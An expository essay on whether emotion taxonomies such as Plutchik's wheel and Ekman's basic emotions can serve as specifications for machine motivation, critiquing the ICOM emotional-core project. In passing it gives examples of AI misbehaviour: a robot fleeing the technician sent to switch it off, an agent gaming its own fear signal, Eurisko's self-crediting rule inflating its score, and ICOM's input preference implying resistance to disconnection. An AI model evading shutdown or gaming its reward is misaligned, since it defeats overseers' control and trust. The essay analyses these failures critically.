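# Psychological classification schemes as specifications for machine motivation

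## What a classification of human states says, and what a machine's motivation needs

Psychologists have long sorted the states that motivate people into wheels, lists, hierarchies and sets of dimensions. These classification schemes, or taxonomies, variously cover needs, personality traits, values, and emotions such as fear and joy. Clinicians and researchers use them mostly to describe people, but engineers have repeatedly used them as plans for what a machine should want or feel. Such a plan has to be a motivational specification, a description complete enough to build from. It must state what the machine pursues, how strongly, and which aims take priority when they conflict. Trying to build from a single entry in a taxonomy is probably the quickest way to see how much of this is missing.

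### Programming "fear" into a delivery robot

A small hypothetical robot carries parcels along pavements. It has a camera, a distance sensor, a battery gauge and a route that ends at a charging dock. Its programmer wants it to stay out of trouble and turns to the psychologist Robert Plutchik's emotion wheel, which arranges eight emotions in a circle. Fear sits between trust and surprise, opposite anger, with apprehension as its weaker form and terror as its stronger one. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino's *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science* explains that Plutchik also gave fear a purpose, protection, and tied it to an impulse to move away from something. So the programmer creates a variable F, names it "fear", and lets it run from 0 to 1.

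A specification needs **triggers** stated in terms the machine can detect, but nothing in the entry connects F to the sensors. A dog running at the robot presumably counts as a trigger, but it is less obvious whether a kerb, a battery at 20 per cent or a late parcel does. The psychologist Ira Roseman has a more explicit rule, that fear follows from an appraisal (an evaluation of an event against one's goals and standards) that the event is uncertain and runs against one's motives. A programmer could code that, but then a lift that may be out of order would set off fear too. The rule also presupposes that the robot already has motives, which the programmer hoped to get from the wheel.

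Suppose the dog settles the matter of triggers. If F simply tracks the distance sensor, it drops to zero when the dog passes behind a parked van. The robot rolls forward, the dog reappears, the robot reverses, and this goes on for as long as the dog stays. F needs some persistence, and the simplest way to provide it is

F(t+1) = λF(t) + s(t), with F capped at 1,

where s(t) is the danger signal in each second and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the level that survives into the next second. With λ at 0.9, F halves in about 6.6 seconds once the dog has gone. With λ at 0.999 it takes about 693 seconds, and the robot is still creeping along several streets later. Both robots are "afraid" by the standard of the wheel, where apprehension, fear and terror form an order of intensity with no clock attached. The missing item here is **dynamics over time**.

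A specification has to fix each state's **effect on choice**, because setting F to 0.7 doesn't determine what the robot does. The robot can't safely move away from a dog if the only open direction is the road, and if a low battery has raised F, there is nothing to move away from. Perceiving a danger also doesn't always produce an urge to avoid it. Scarantino gives the example of a lion tamer, who perceives the lion as dangerous but has no urge to avoid it. In a machine, somebody has to specify how perceiving a danger affects action. F might forbid certain moves, penalize them, lower the speed or only turn the camera, and the robot would behave differently in each case.

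The battery makes the choice harder. At the corner where the dog is waiting, the robot has 35 units of charge. Finishing the round and reaching the dock takes 30. A detour around the dog adds 12, which would leave the robot stranded 7 units short. Turning straight back to the dock takes 15 and makes five parcels late. Suppose the programmer sets a penalty of 40 for stranding, 2 for each late parcel and W for damage, and the dog damages one passing robot in twenty. Going past the dog then has an expected penalty of 0.05W, against 40 for the detour and 10 for turning back, so the robot passes the dog if W is below 200 and turns back if W is above it. F would presumably scale W, so that a more frightened robot turns back sooner, but the wheel doesn't help the programmer choose W. It arranges emotions by resemblance, leaves out parcels and charge, and provides no way to weigh an emotion against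 anything else, which is a matter of **trade-offs**.

Then a technician jogs up to switch the robot off. The sensors register her much as they did the dog, as something approaching fast and already within two metres. The code runs as written, and the robot drives away from the one person with the authority to stop it. A week later it rolls into a flooded underpass with F at zero, because the code has no rule for standing water. Frightened people often do better. Scarantino points out that besides the old tendencies to flee and hide, they can fall back on a learned one, such as phoning the emergency services. To apply "fear" to the flood but not to the technician, the machine needs some representation of what the fear is for. The fifth and last demand on a motivational specification is **sound behaviour in situations nobody planned for**.

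The wheel meets none of the five, but it would be unfair to call that a defect, because the wheel is a descriptive scheme. It sorts behaviour that already exists, as a field guide helps a walker tell a sparrow from a finch. A generative scheme contains enough mechanism to produce the behaviour. Plutchik regarded emotions as hypothetical constructs that a scientist infers from several kinds of evidence, and compared them to atoms and genes.

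### How psychologists make the schemes

If the categories in a good taxonomy match the parts of the underlying mechanism, an engineer might only need to fill in numbers. Whether they match depends on how the taxonomy's makers arrived at them.

Many emotion schemes began with words. Participants rate how similar pairs of emotion words are, and an algorithm places the words on a map so that the distances match the ratings as closely as possible. James Russell's circular map of emotions has valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) along one axis and arousal (how activated or calm) along the other. Such a map is good evidence about emotion concepts. Terror lies close to panic because speakers treat the two words as similar, whether or not the states share a cause. Languages also categorize emotions differently, and some have a single word for anger and sadness. Questionnaires about remembered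 or imagined emotions may have a related problem. Scarantino notes that the answers may reflect associations between the concepts of anger and insult rather than the thoughts that actually made people angry.

Trait and mood schemes lean more on factor analysis. People rate themselves on dozens of items, and the analyst looks for a few underlying factors that would account for the correlations. In the standard model with uncorrelated factors,

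Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where Σ holds the correlations among the items, Λ the loadings (how strongly each item goes with each factor) and Ψ whatever is peculiar to single items. Now rotate the factors by any orthogonal matrix R. Since RRᵀ is the identity, (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, and the new factors fit exactly as well as the old ones. The correlations cannot pick out the true axes; analysts choose a rotation by convention, usually for ease of reading.

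For description this hardly matters, but for building it does. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed a model of mood whose axes sit at 45 degrees to valence and arousal, with positive and negative affect as two separate systems. An engineer who copies Russell's axes gives the robot one dial running from bad to good. An engineer who copies Watson and Tellegen's gives it two, and both can be high at once, as when an urgent parcel lies just beyond the dog. Choosing between those designs takes evidence of another kind. (Factors that describe how people differ from one another also need not correspond to any process inside one of them.)

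Clinical judgement gets closer to causes, because a clinician watches one person's motives conflict over months. Henry Murray and his colleagues listed roughly twenty needs in the 1930s, based on intensive study of about fifty young men. A weakness of this method is that the same observers invent the categories and decide which cases fit them. They also rely on self-reports, and people have limited insight into the causes of their own behaviour and readily make up plausible explanations.

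Cross-cultural surveys can show that a category is more than a local habit of speech. They are less useful for explaining why it recurs, because shared biology would produce much the same pattern as problems every society has faced, such as predators and cheats. The details also vary between cultures. Batja Mesquita and Nico Frijda documented that anger in Japan consists of a partly different set of responses from anger in the United States.

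All four methods lack intervention. To learn what a state causes, researchers have to change the state, or change what leads to it, and observe the result. Scarantino reports that some recent appraisal research does this by altering real situations and measuring particular components of emotion, though how far the results support appraisal theory is still disputed.

### A name on a variable

A reader who finds a variable named "fear" in the robot's code will probably credit it with more than its few lines can do. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" in an April 1976 newsletter article that made fun of his own field. A programmer gives part of a program a label such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL in the hope that the part deserves it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the central passage, where McDermott says that a researcher who does this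 is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and misleads himself most of all. His remedy was to rename the main loop G0034 and then see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a short appreciation that borrows the title of McDermott's article, adds that McDermott admitted to making these mistakes himself.

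The robot does badly on this test. Its G0034 rises when an object approaches quickly, decays by a tenth each second and raises the penalty for driving forward. Few people would guess "fear" from that description. Human fear also narrows attention, leaves memories and makes a person avoid the place where it happened. A safety reviewer who reads the name "fear" may assume that G0034 has these effects too, and never ask about the underpass.

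Mitchell argues that such names mislead the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. She therefore rejects the defence that the names are harmless shorthand because engineers know what their variables do. She extends the point to benchmarks. When programs outscored people on tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in the title, headlines said that computers read better than humans, although the tests covered only narrow versions of those skills. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, find that experts, too, still fall into intentional language that presupposes the agency in dispute. They accept that an AI system's behaviour may support talk of goals or memory in a functional, "as-if" sense, but stronger claims need separate evidence for each capacity. McDermott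 seems best read in the same way, as allowing a programmer to use the name "fear" only after demonstrating that it fits.

### Whether emotion is a part at all

The philosopher Aaron Sloman raised a more radical objection, which applies even if a programmer labels everything honestly. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argued that emotions are processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. A real or imagined violation of one motive can disturb the processes that other motives have started. On this view, understanding emotions requires studying motives and the whole architecture of a mind. In an online discussion in January 1990, a correspondent suggested that emotions might emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive. Sloman answered "Yes" and pointed to the 1981 paper.

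On this view the programmer should delete F. The robot needs several standing motives (deliver on time, keep some charge, avoid damage), a planner that can work on only one problem at a time, and a monitor that can interrupt it. When the dog appears, the monitor suspends route planning. The delivery motive keeps coming back, the planner starts and drops one plan after another, and the camera stays on the dog. If anything in the robot should be called "fear", it is this whole disturbance, which no line of code contains.

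The idea of breaking in comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. According to Scarantino, Simon defined motivation in 1967 as whatever controls attention at a given time, and argued that a system with many goals also needs an interrupt system, which detects urgent needs and replaces the current goal in response. Such a need may come from a loud noise, intense hunger or the memory of an insult. Simon thought that much of what people call emotional behaviour is closely connected with these interrupts, and that any information-processing system, including a computer, could have them.

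The five demands still apply under Sloman's argument. A designer has to decide how urgent a need must be before the monitor interrupts, and what happens when two needs are urgent enough at once. But the demands now apply to motives and how the system manages them, and emotion words come later, as names for what the architecture does under strain.

Psychologists disagree along similar lines, and an engineer who borrows a taxonomy takes a side, often without noticing. Plutchik treats an emotion as a program inside the organism that causes action by producing an impulse, which thought and circumstances then shape into behaviour. A builder who follows him writes a fear module that feeds the planner. Frijda identified the emotion with the readiness to act itself. This readiness has "control precedence", meaning that it interrupts other activity, prepares the body and mind, and persists against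 distraction. A builder who follows Frijda writes no separate fear module, because fear is a state of the planner. For Klaus Scherer, emotions are by-products that emerge when appraisals of an important event synchronise bodily changes, motivation, expression and feeling, so there is no program that produces anger. A builder who follows Scherer writes goals and appraisals, and can at most log the emotions that result.

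In Silvan Tomkins's version of the causal view, emotions motivate people through how they feel, so people act to end unpleasant ones and prolong pleasant ones. A robot built on this view would be rewarded for lowering F, which ought to worry engineers because the easiest way to lower F is to point the camera at a wall.

Tying each emotion to one kind of action also fits the evidence poorly. Fear of a rat and disgust at it can both lead to avoidance, while anger at a colleague may lead to a quarrel or to avoiding her. A theorist can keep the link by describing the action more broadly, so that anger becomes a tendency to relate negatively to whatever obstructs one's goals. The psychologist Agnes Moors objects that the broader the description, the less it predicts. The broad version is useless to a programmer for much the same reason, since an instruction like "respond suitably to danger" only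 restates the task.

### The case for copying people

The best reason to borrow from psychology despite all this is that humans are the only working example of general motivation. An ordinary person balances hunger, safety, work and loyalty for decades, in circumstances no designer foresaw, and mostly copes. No engineered system has a comparable record. The example is flawed, since human motivation also produces phobias, addictions and feuds, and it did not evolve for tasks we give machines, such as delivering parcels. Still, it is a reason to study how people manage before designing a system from nothing.

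The borrowing need not involve any claim that the machine feels something. Scarantino says one advantage of motivational theories is that researchers can study emotions in animals through behaviour without first proving that animals have feelings, and the same seems true for robots. In his account, a special emotion program is worth having when the problem it solves recurs reliably, needs several systems to act together, has no single response that works every time, and has serious consequences if handled badly. Dogs on the pavement arguably meet these conditions, while a lift that is out of order probably does not.

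Some researchers have also argued that intelligence itself needs something like emotion, and Simon's work on interrupts is one example. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, suggested in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions. He later described emotional states as different ways of thinking, each of which turns some mental resources on and others off. The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave clinical evidence in *Descartes' Error* (1994). His patient Elliot still had normal intelligence after surgery for a brain tumour, but had lost most of his emotional responses and, with them, the ability to run his life. He could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a set of papers.

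Simon's argument carries more weight for machines than Damasio's because it rests on the task. Any system with several goals, limited attention and a world that can turn dangerous needs some way to drop what it is doing. Damasio's argument rests on human brains, which seem to use emotion to discard most options before deliberation starts. A planner that discards options by some other means would not share Elliot's problem. Neither argument supports a particular list of emotions, so a designer could accept both and still have no reason to prefer Plutchik's eight to the 27 categories that researchers at Berkeley derived from people's responses to 2,185 short videos.

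The remaining advantage is legibility. People who supervise a machine already know roughly what fear is, what tends to trigger it and what a frightened creature may do next, but they know none of this about G0034. If a robot flees from a technician and the log shows "fear 0.9, approaching object", an engineer can see at once what went wrong, provided that the variable still does what its name suggests.

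## Emotion wheels as the core of a motivational system

In the mid-2010s David Kelley began building a system intended to have general intelligence, with an emotion wheel at its centre. He called the design the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM) and later worked on it with Mark Waser, who had been writing about how to give machines safe motives. ICOM's emotion values determine what the system is motivated to do, whereas many engineers use a taxonomy of emotions just to label recordings or choose a character's facial expression. The first version drew on a therapist's chart of feelings and the second on Plutchik's wheel, so the project tests fairly directly how much of a machine's motivation such a scheme can supply.

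### Plutchik's eight emotions

The wheel is the best-known part of a larger theory, which Plutchik set out in *A General Psychoevolutionary Theory of Emotion* (1980). He started from problems that every animal has to solve, such as finding food, avoiding injury and telling a mate from an enemy. Species solve them in very different ways, but Plutchik thought that a few basic patterns recur at every level of evolution, and he based his eight primary emotions on those patterns. In his theory, an emotion is a chain that runs from an event through an evaluation and a feeling to behaviour, which has a useful effect if it works. The table below gives his example for each primary emotion, with opposites in neighbouring rows.

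| Emotion | Event | Evaluation | Behaviour | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Threat | Danger | Fleeing | Protection |
| Anger | Obstacle | Enemy | Biting, hitting | Destruction |
| Joy | Potential mate | Possess | Courting, mating | Reproduction |
| Sadness | Loss of a valued person | Isolation | Crying for help | Reintegration |
| Trust | Member of the group | Friend | Grooming, sharing | Affiliation |
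| Disgust | Gruesome object | Poison | Vomiting, pushing away | Rejection |
| Anticipation | New territory | What's out there? | Examining, mapping | Exploration |
| Surprise | Sudden new object | What is it? | Stopping, alerting | Orientation |

Emotions are opposites on the wheel when they imply contrary actions or circumstances. Fear implies flight and anger implies attack, while joy implies gain and sadness implies loss. Trust involves taking something in, and disgust involves expelling it. Anticipation concerns the predictable, and surprise concerns the unpredictable.

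Each emotion also varies in intensity. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *A model of primary emotions*, describes the full model as a cone, with intensity on the vertical axis and similar emotions in adjacent sectors. A flattened drawing of the cone shows mixtures of neighbouring emotions in the gaps between their sectors. Plutchik regarded every emotion outside the eight primary emotions as a mixture or derivative of them.

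In Plutchik's theory, the chain from threat to fear to flight can break. A person may misjudge the threat, repress the fear, or stay put because running away would look cowardly. Plutchik also held that people evaluate most events as both good and bad, which he said is why inner conflict is so common. He didn't give a rule for settling these conflicts, and a psychologist can describe them without one.

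### What the ratings support

Plutchik and his colleague H. R. Conte used 40 emotion words to test the order of emotions on the wheel. Judges compared each word with three reference words on a seven-point scale from "identical" to "completely opposite", and the researchers converted the ratings into angles, with 180 degrees for opposites and 90 for unrelated words. The words spread around the whole circle, in almost the order Plutchik had proposed in 1962. Ten gloomy words, including "lonely", "guilty" and "hopeless", fell within 37 degrees of one another. Judges also rated the 40 words on 20 scales of connotation. A factor analysis of those ratings gave a second set of angles, which correlated with the first at 0.90.

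This is decent evidence that English emotion words form something like a circle, but it doesn't show that there are eight primary emotions, because one can divide a circle into six or twelve sectors just as easily. Two factors accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in the connotation ratings, which fits a rival theory at least as well. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, makes "core affect", a person's current valence and arousal, central to emotion. In his account, an emotional episode begins when the person attributes that state to a cause. A builder who followed Russell would need one number each for valence and arousal and a mechanism for attributing causes, but no variable for fear.

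The evidence for opposites is weaker than it looks. Plutchik's examples of words nearly 180 degrees apart are "interested" and "disinterested", "affectionate" and "unaffectionate", and "obedient" and "disobedient". Placing those words opposite each other mainly shows that the judges understood the prefixes. It doesn't show whether anger and fear suppress each other in the same individual, which a builder needs to know. A parent whose child has just run into the road is often frightened and furious at once, and a single scale from anger to fear couldn't represent that.

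For the blends, judges imagined mixing two primary emotions and named the result. They called anger with sadness envy, and expectation with fear anxiety. But envy also requires the belief that somebody else has what one wants, which the blend leaves out. A widower who blames the hospital may be as angry and sad as an envious colleague without envying anyone. The exercise also did not induce two emotions in anyone and observe the result. Plutchik's support for the wheel consists largely of judgements about words, although he himself gave ten reasons to distrust verbal reports of emotion. He also described an experiment in which angry students rated themselves as more happy than angry, apparently for fear of losing extra exam points.

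Other methods produce different numbers of emotions. Paul Ekman's work on faces led to six and Jaak Panksepp's work on mammalian brains to seven. In *HICEM*, Wortman and Wang grouped 1,720 emotion-related words by their word vectors, strings of numbers that encode how people use a word in text. Their procedure recommended 11 groups in French, 15 in Mandarin and 15 across six languages, and it did not recommend eight for any language. The exact numbers deserve little trust, since they depend on a rule of thumb for when to stop adding groups, and the final 15 include "unhealthy" and "honest", which are not usually considered emotions.

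Wortman and Wang also repeat an earlier criticism that Plutchik's model is too simple and lacks a strong empirical foundation. The wheel had mixed results in their own comparison of existing schemes. The full version has 32 labels for intensities and blends, but many of them overlap, so it covered the English vocabulary only about as well as their own fifteen words (0.461 against 0.458 on a scale of similarity). Thirty words picked at random preserved slightly more information about the English vocabulary than the wheel did, though the wheel was slightly ahead over all six languages. When ten people per scheme labelled ten short videos, those using the wheel agreed 15 per cent of the time, the lowest figure for any of the seven schemes. The study was small, and longer lists naturally produce more disagreement, but GoEmotions (28 labels) and Cowen's list (27) did a little better.

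### From a therapist's wheel to ICOM

In *Critical Nature of Emotions in Artificial General Intelligence*, Kelley (2016) based his case for an emotional core on Damasio's patients, one of whom drove calmly to the hospital over icy roads and then spent half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next appointment. Kelley concluded that emotions assign value in the human mind, and that a machine meant to behave like a human mind needs something that does the same. He looked for it in clinical psychology and deliberately avoided models based on factor analysis. He associated those models with the biology of emotion, although a factor analysis of ratings has no special connection with biology.

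His first choice was the Feeling Wheel, which the psychotherapist Gloria Willcox designed to help clients name their feelings. It has 72 words, with broad ones such as "mad", "sad" and "scared" in the middle and more specific ones towards the rim. A client who can only say "sad" can move outwards and settle on "lonely" or "ashamed". Overlapping words are acceptable for this purpose, and a missing word does little harm because the client can supply it. In a program, nobody supplies the missing words, and two overlapping variables may count the same event twice.

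Kelley used a simplified Willcox wheel in Series 3 of the ICOM core and found it cumbersome and computationally demanding. This may be because 72 emotions need 5,184 settings if each can influence every other and its own next value, while eight need 64. The team's more basic complaint was that the wheel names feelings but provides no way for some of them to give rise to others. Series 4 therefore used Plutchik's eight emotions. The team also rejected the Ortony, Clore and Collins model, which derives emotions from appraisals. Plutchik's model still requires appraisal, though, because his first postulate about thought and emotion is that every emotion presupposes an evaluation.

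Plutchik's smaller wheel is generative in a sense that Willcox's isn't. Its eight values, at varying strengths, can represent far more than 72 states, as three coloured lights on a screen can produce millions of colours. But the wheel doesn't determine which values rise when a message arrives, or how a rise in fear affects anger a moment later. It too is descriptive if a generative scheme must contain enough mechanism to produce behaviour.

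Plutchik's wider theory comes closer to a motivational system because it links events to evaluations, behaviour and effects, but the software version left out most of these links. Kelley found it "ironic" that Plutchik thought nobody could model emotions mathematically, since a program could store one decimal number for each emotion. Storing the numbers is easy, but the builders also had to add rules for changing them.

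### How the core works

Suppose a familiar user sends ICOM a message after an hour of silence. The system first turns the input into a "context tree", a branching structure whose nodes represent ideas and carry emotional values. The user's node might have a trust value of 0.6 because of earlier exchanges, and the node for the silence might carry some sadness. The core then evaluates the tree against the two sets of emotion values that make up its current state. The "conscious" set changes quickly with the current input, while the "subconscious" set changes slowly and so keeps a trace of what came before. A hierarchy of needs, resembling Maslow's, affects how much the input matters. Finally, a matrix of rules updates the values, and the cycle starts again with the next tree.

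The core leaves the details of actions to separate "subconscious" processes. To make the system do a particular job, a builder limits it to the actions the job allows and attaches pleasure to the right inputs. Kelley calls this biasing. The system tries combinations of actions and selects among them by how much pleasure they bring, a process he compares to an evolutionary algorithm. Because the system stores contexts as it processes them, two copies with different histories can develop different personalities.

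Kelley writes that names such as "fear" mean nothing inside ICOM, and that only the matrix and the relationships among the values matter. This answers McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics only if the relationships resemble those of actual fear. The case for ICOM therefore depends on about 64 settings that the wheel doesn't supply.

Small differences in those settings can determine whether emotions grow or fade. Suppose fear and anger each keep 80 per cent of their level from one cycle to the next and add 30 per cent of the other's. If both start at 0.1, they reach 0.11 after one cycle and 0.121 after two, and with no new input they keep doubling about every seven cycles until they hit a ceiling. If they add only 10 per cent of each other's level, both shrink by a tenth per cycle. Plutchik made fear and anger opposites, which might suggest that each should reduce the other, but doesn't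 determine by how much. Kelley acknowledges that if the values drift too far, ICOM could become "unstable or mentally ill" by human standards.

### The isolation study

To test how the core responded to bad treatment, the team gave Series 3 a stream of input, cut it off for a time, and then supplied input that the system would register as pain. The conscious values responded as expected, but the subconscious values moved the other way, as if the system enjoyed the pain. After six weeks of working through the mathematics by hand and consulting outside psychologists, the team concluded that ICOM preferred any input, even painful input, to none.

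In the title of their 2017 paper, *Human-like Emotional Responses in a Simplified Independent Core Observer Model System*, Kelley and Waser liken their system's emotional responses to people's. The comparison is plausible. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people sat alone in a room for 15 minutes and could only think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. Twelve of 18 men and six of 24 women shocked themselves, although all of them had said earlier that they would pay to avoid it.

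But a system with almost nothing in it can show the same split between conscious and subconscious values. Let a fast reading equal the value of the current input, or zero when there is none. Let a slow reading u move a tenth of the way towards a target r in each cycle:

u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.1 × (r − u(t)).

During isolation the target is −d, where d is a penalty for having no input. When an input of value x arrives, the target becomes x + b, where b is a bonus for receiving any input. If d is 0.4 and b is 0.2, the slow reading, u, settles at −0.4 during a long isolation. Pain worth −0.5 then lowers the fast reading from 0 to −0.5 but raises the slow one towards its new target of −0.3, and after ten cycles the slow reading is about −0.335. An observer could report that the system suffers consciously and feels better subconsciously. If d is 0.2 instead, the same pain lowers the slow reading from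 −0.2 towards −0.3, so the system no longer appears to like pain.

These equations, which are not ICOM's own, show that the result requires little. The slow reading improves whenever b + d is larger than the pain, and the programmer chooses both numbers. "Enjoy" is also too strong a word for a change from −0.4 to −0.335, since the state is only less unpleasant.

The evidence therefore seems to favour the simpler explanation that ICOM preferred pain to silence because its hand-set values made silence worse. The team could also derive the result on paper, which supports the same explanation. Those values might still capture something true about people, but the evidence for that would have to come from behaviour that nobody had set in advance. One could raise the pain until the preference reversed, or vary the length of the isolation, and compare the turning points with those of human volunteers.

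Kelley repeated the study on Series 4, running 3.15 million cycles across 40 experiments. Twenty were controls with random context trees and no isolation, ten combined random trees with isolation, and ten combined sensory input with isolation. Kelley reports that Series 4 responded similarly to Series 3, but doesn't give the size of the effect. The controls can show that isolation made a difference, but not whether the difference came from something human-like or from one entry in the matrix. To test that, the team would have had to change the entry and keep the input the same, rather than run more cycles on the same settings.

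The design is also somewhat circular. Kelley describes the isolation study as one of the best tools for tuning the matrix so that the system's reactions fall within human norms. This is a sensible use, but if builders adjust a system until its responses look human, those responses can't also be independent evidence that the design is human-like.

### Claims and outside checks

Kelley called Series 4 the first version of ICOM capable of subjective experience and of an emotional landscape as complex as that observed in humans. He described consciousness in ICOM as designed rather than emergent. The claim about complexity appears to rest on Plutchik's wheel, which is supposed to cover the full range of human emotion, so that a core implementing the whole wheel would have the same range. This inference fails because a system can represent that many states without having the organisation of a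 mind. Kelley left the measurement of subjective experience to future work, and considered the assessment method he had in mind too subjective as it stood.

He planned a more informative test, which would compare ICOM's emotional evaluations of simple English with people's. The model could fail this test, provided that the sentences differed from any used for tuning. Later work went in another direction, and by 2019 Kelley's group had put an ICOM core into a larger system in which human "mediators" supplied context and emotional ratings. Good performance by that system would be hard to attribute to the core, because people did part of the evaluation. No outside group seems to have reproduced the isolation study. Psychologists helped with Series 3, but they were interpreting the team's own results, which is a much weaker check than independent replication.

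### Emotions a machine cannot rewrite

In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Mark Waser (2014) gave a different reason for building emotional machines, which was safety. He argued that a moral sense keeps people in check where rationality often doesn't. People are prone to greed and addiction, but guilt and shame, which they can't simply edit away, usually save them. He wanted a machine to have moral emotions that it couldn't simply edit away either.

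His example of what happens otherwise is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and scored their worth. One rule soon reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever some part of the program made a valuable conjecture. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could also have reached any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't modify it.

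Waser based the content of the moral emotions on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality as whatever regulates selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible. He proposed scoring an action by how it affects other individuals' pursuit of goals that almost everyone has, such as survival, self-improvement and community. His one unbreakable emotional rule was that no machine should want to be without peers, because a single entity of unmatched power would endanger everyone else.

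*Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, a companion paper by Morgan Waser, connects emotions to five drives. Fear and pain serve self-preservation, greed serves the collection of resources, and loneliness, gratitude and pity serve community. For a builder, this is a better starting point than a wheel because the drives supply motives and the emotions provide feedback on them. However, some emotions may come from more than one drive. Disgust may come from morality or from the danger of bad food, and surprise from curiosity or self-preservation. The scheme also doesn't assign strengths to the drives, so it can't determine what a machine should do when community and self-preservation conflict.

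Critics doubted that sociability would restrain a powerful machine. Mark Waser had argued that any intelligence with foresight will cooperate, because others soon turn on selfish ones. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied that a sufficiently powerful AI needn't worry about such retaliation. Waser answered that many diverse minds outperform a single huge one, so cooperation eventually wins. He conceded that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath long enough to be a problem, which is the main reason he wanted the emotions built in from the start.

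The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that sealing off a machine's goals wouldn't work in the long run, and preferred a single benevolent goal from which all the others follow. Waser objected that this works only if the goal contains no contradiction and nothing can supplant it, by accident or malice. His own proposal has a similar weakness, since protecting an emotion from change doesn't make it the right emotion. It also departs from the human model, because he says people's reasoning can override their moral sense, sometimes wisely, while the machine's emotions are meant to overrule any calculation.

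In the later isolation result, ICOM ranked painful input above no input. A system with this preference has some reason to provoke people who ignore it, and to avoid being switched off or disconnected, since either would end its input. Whether ICOM could do these things would depend on the actions its builders allowed. A preference for input also isn't a drive for community, since a stream of random data might satisfy it as well as company would. Anyone who locks emotions into a machine needs to find such preferences beforehand. Kelley's team found this one unexpectedly, in a system they had built themselves, and took six weeks to explain it.

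## Six basic emotions and the machines built to read them from faces

Paul Ekman's list of basic emotions has probably shaped more software than any other emotion taxonomy, though mostly software that tries to read people's emotions. Ekman, an American psychologist, argued that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have an evolutionary origin, a facial expression and a pattern of bodily change. Plutchik supported his wheel largely with judgements about words, whereas researchers can check Ekman's list against faces, heartbeats and brain scans. If each emotion had a fixed outward sign, a builder would have some reason to think the six categories match real parts of the human mind.

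### Ekman's claim

In 1872 Darwin described a set of human expressions that he thought were universal. Nearly a century later, Silvan Tomkins helped Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, refine the list. Ekman recalled in an article with Keltner that he and Izard had separately shown Tomkins's photographs to people in several literate cultures in the late 1960s. Viewers largely agreed about which emotion went with each face. Ekman then visited the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had much less contact with the West. He told them short stories and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs, and they mostly chose the faces he had predicted.

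By 1992 Ekman had expanded his list of the characteristics of a basic emotion, which *The Confrustion Constellation* gives as speed of onset, duration, automatic appraisal and coherent responses. Suppose a driver cuts in front of a cyclist. On Ekman's account, the cyclist appraises the event before she has time to think, her brow drops, her lips tighten, her heart speeds up, and the emotion soon passes unless something renews it. Ekman thought such emotions evolved to "mobilize an organism to deal quickly with important interpersonal encounters". He also treated each emotion as a family of related states, with frustration in the anger family.

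*A Call for Conceptual Clarity* describes Ekman's emotions as biologically programmed packages of responses. An engineer could picture a subroutine called ANGER that sets the face, the pulse and the urge to act together. Such a package would specify more about motivation than an emotion wheel does. Automatic appraisal partly specifies what triggers an emotion, and quick onset and short duration limit how it unfolds over time. But a cyclist who is angry with a driver and late for work still has to weigh one concern against the other, and the package includes no rule for doing so.

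### From muscle movements to labels

In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, a method for recording facial movements. A trained coder watches a video and notes which numbered "action units" appear. Unit 4 lowers the brow, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. None of the units names an emotion. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* explains that researchers who want to infer emotions need something extra, such as a companion scheme called EMFACS. The inferred emotion can be wrong even when the coder has recorded every movement correctly. In EMFACS, units 6 and 12 together indicate happiness, while units 4, 5, 7 and 23 (a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips) indicate anger.

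According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), Darwin stipulated these facial recipes, using photographs by the neurologist Duchenne and drawings by the anatomist Charles Bell, rather than discovering them by watching emotional people.

Engineers often built emotion-recognition software by collecting photographs of people posing the six expressions, labelling each with the intended emotion, and training a classifier to predict the label. The classifier typically had six outputs, or seven with "neutral". Microsoft's commercial service also included contempt, for a total of eight. Microsoft told customers on its website that people in all cultures communicate these emotions with particular expressions.

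Many such classifiers end by turning their raw scores z into confidences that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose a man squints into low sun, and a classifier with seven outputs, one for each of Ekman's six emotions and one for "neutral", scores anger at 2 and everything else at 0. It reports anger with 55 per cent confidence. Adding an eighth output for squinting, with a score of 4, would lower that confidence to 11 per cent, even with the same face and the same score for anger. The original seven outputs include no label for a reaction to glare, concentration or a private joke, so the classifier will label each of these as an emotion or as "neutral".

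### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and her four co-authors, who came from different theoretical traditions, reviewed the evidence for reading emotions from faces. They set four conditions for calling a face the expression of an emotion. Reliability means that people often make the face when they have the emotion, and specificity means that they rarely make it otherwise. Generalizability means that both hold across studies and populations. Validity requires independent evidence that the person is in the emotional state. Following earlier proposals, they counted rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong support, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak.

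Reliability is the probability of the face given the emotion. A machine that reads faces needs the reverse, and Bayes's theorem connects the two:

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl).

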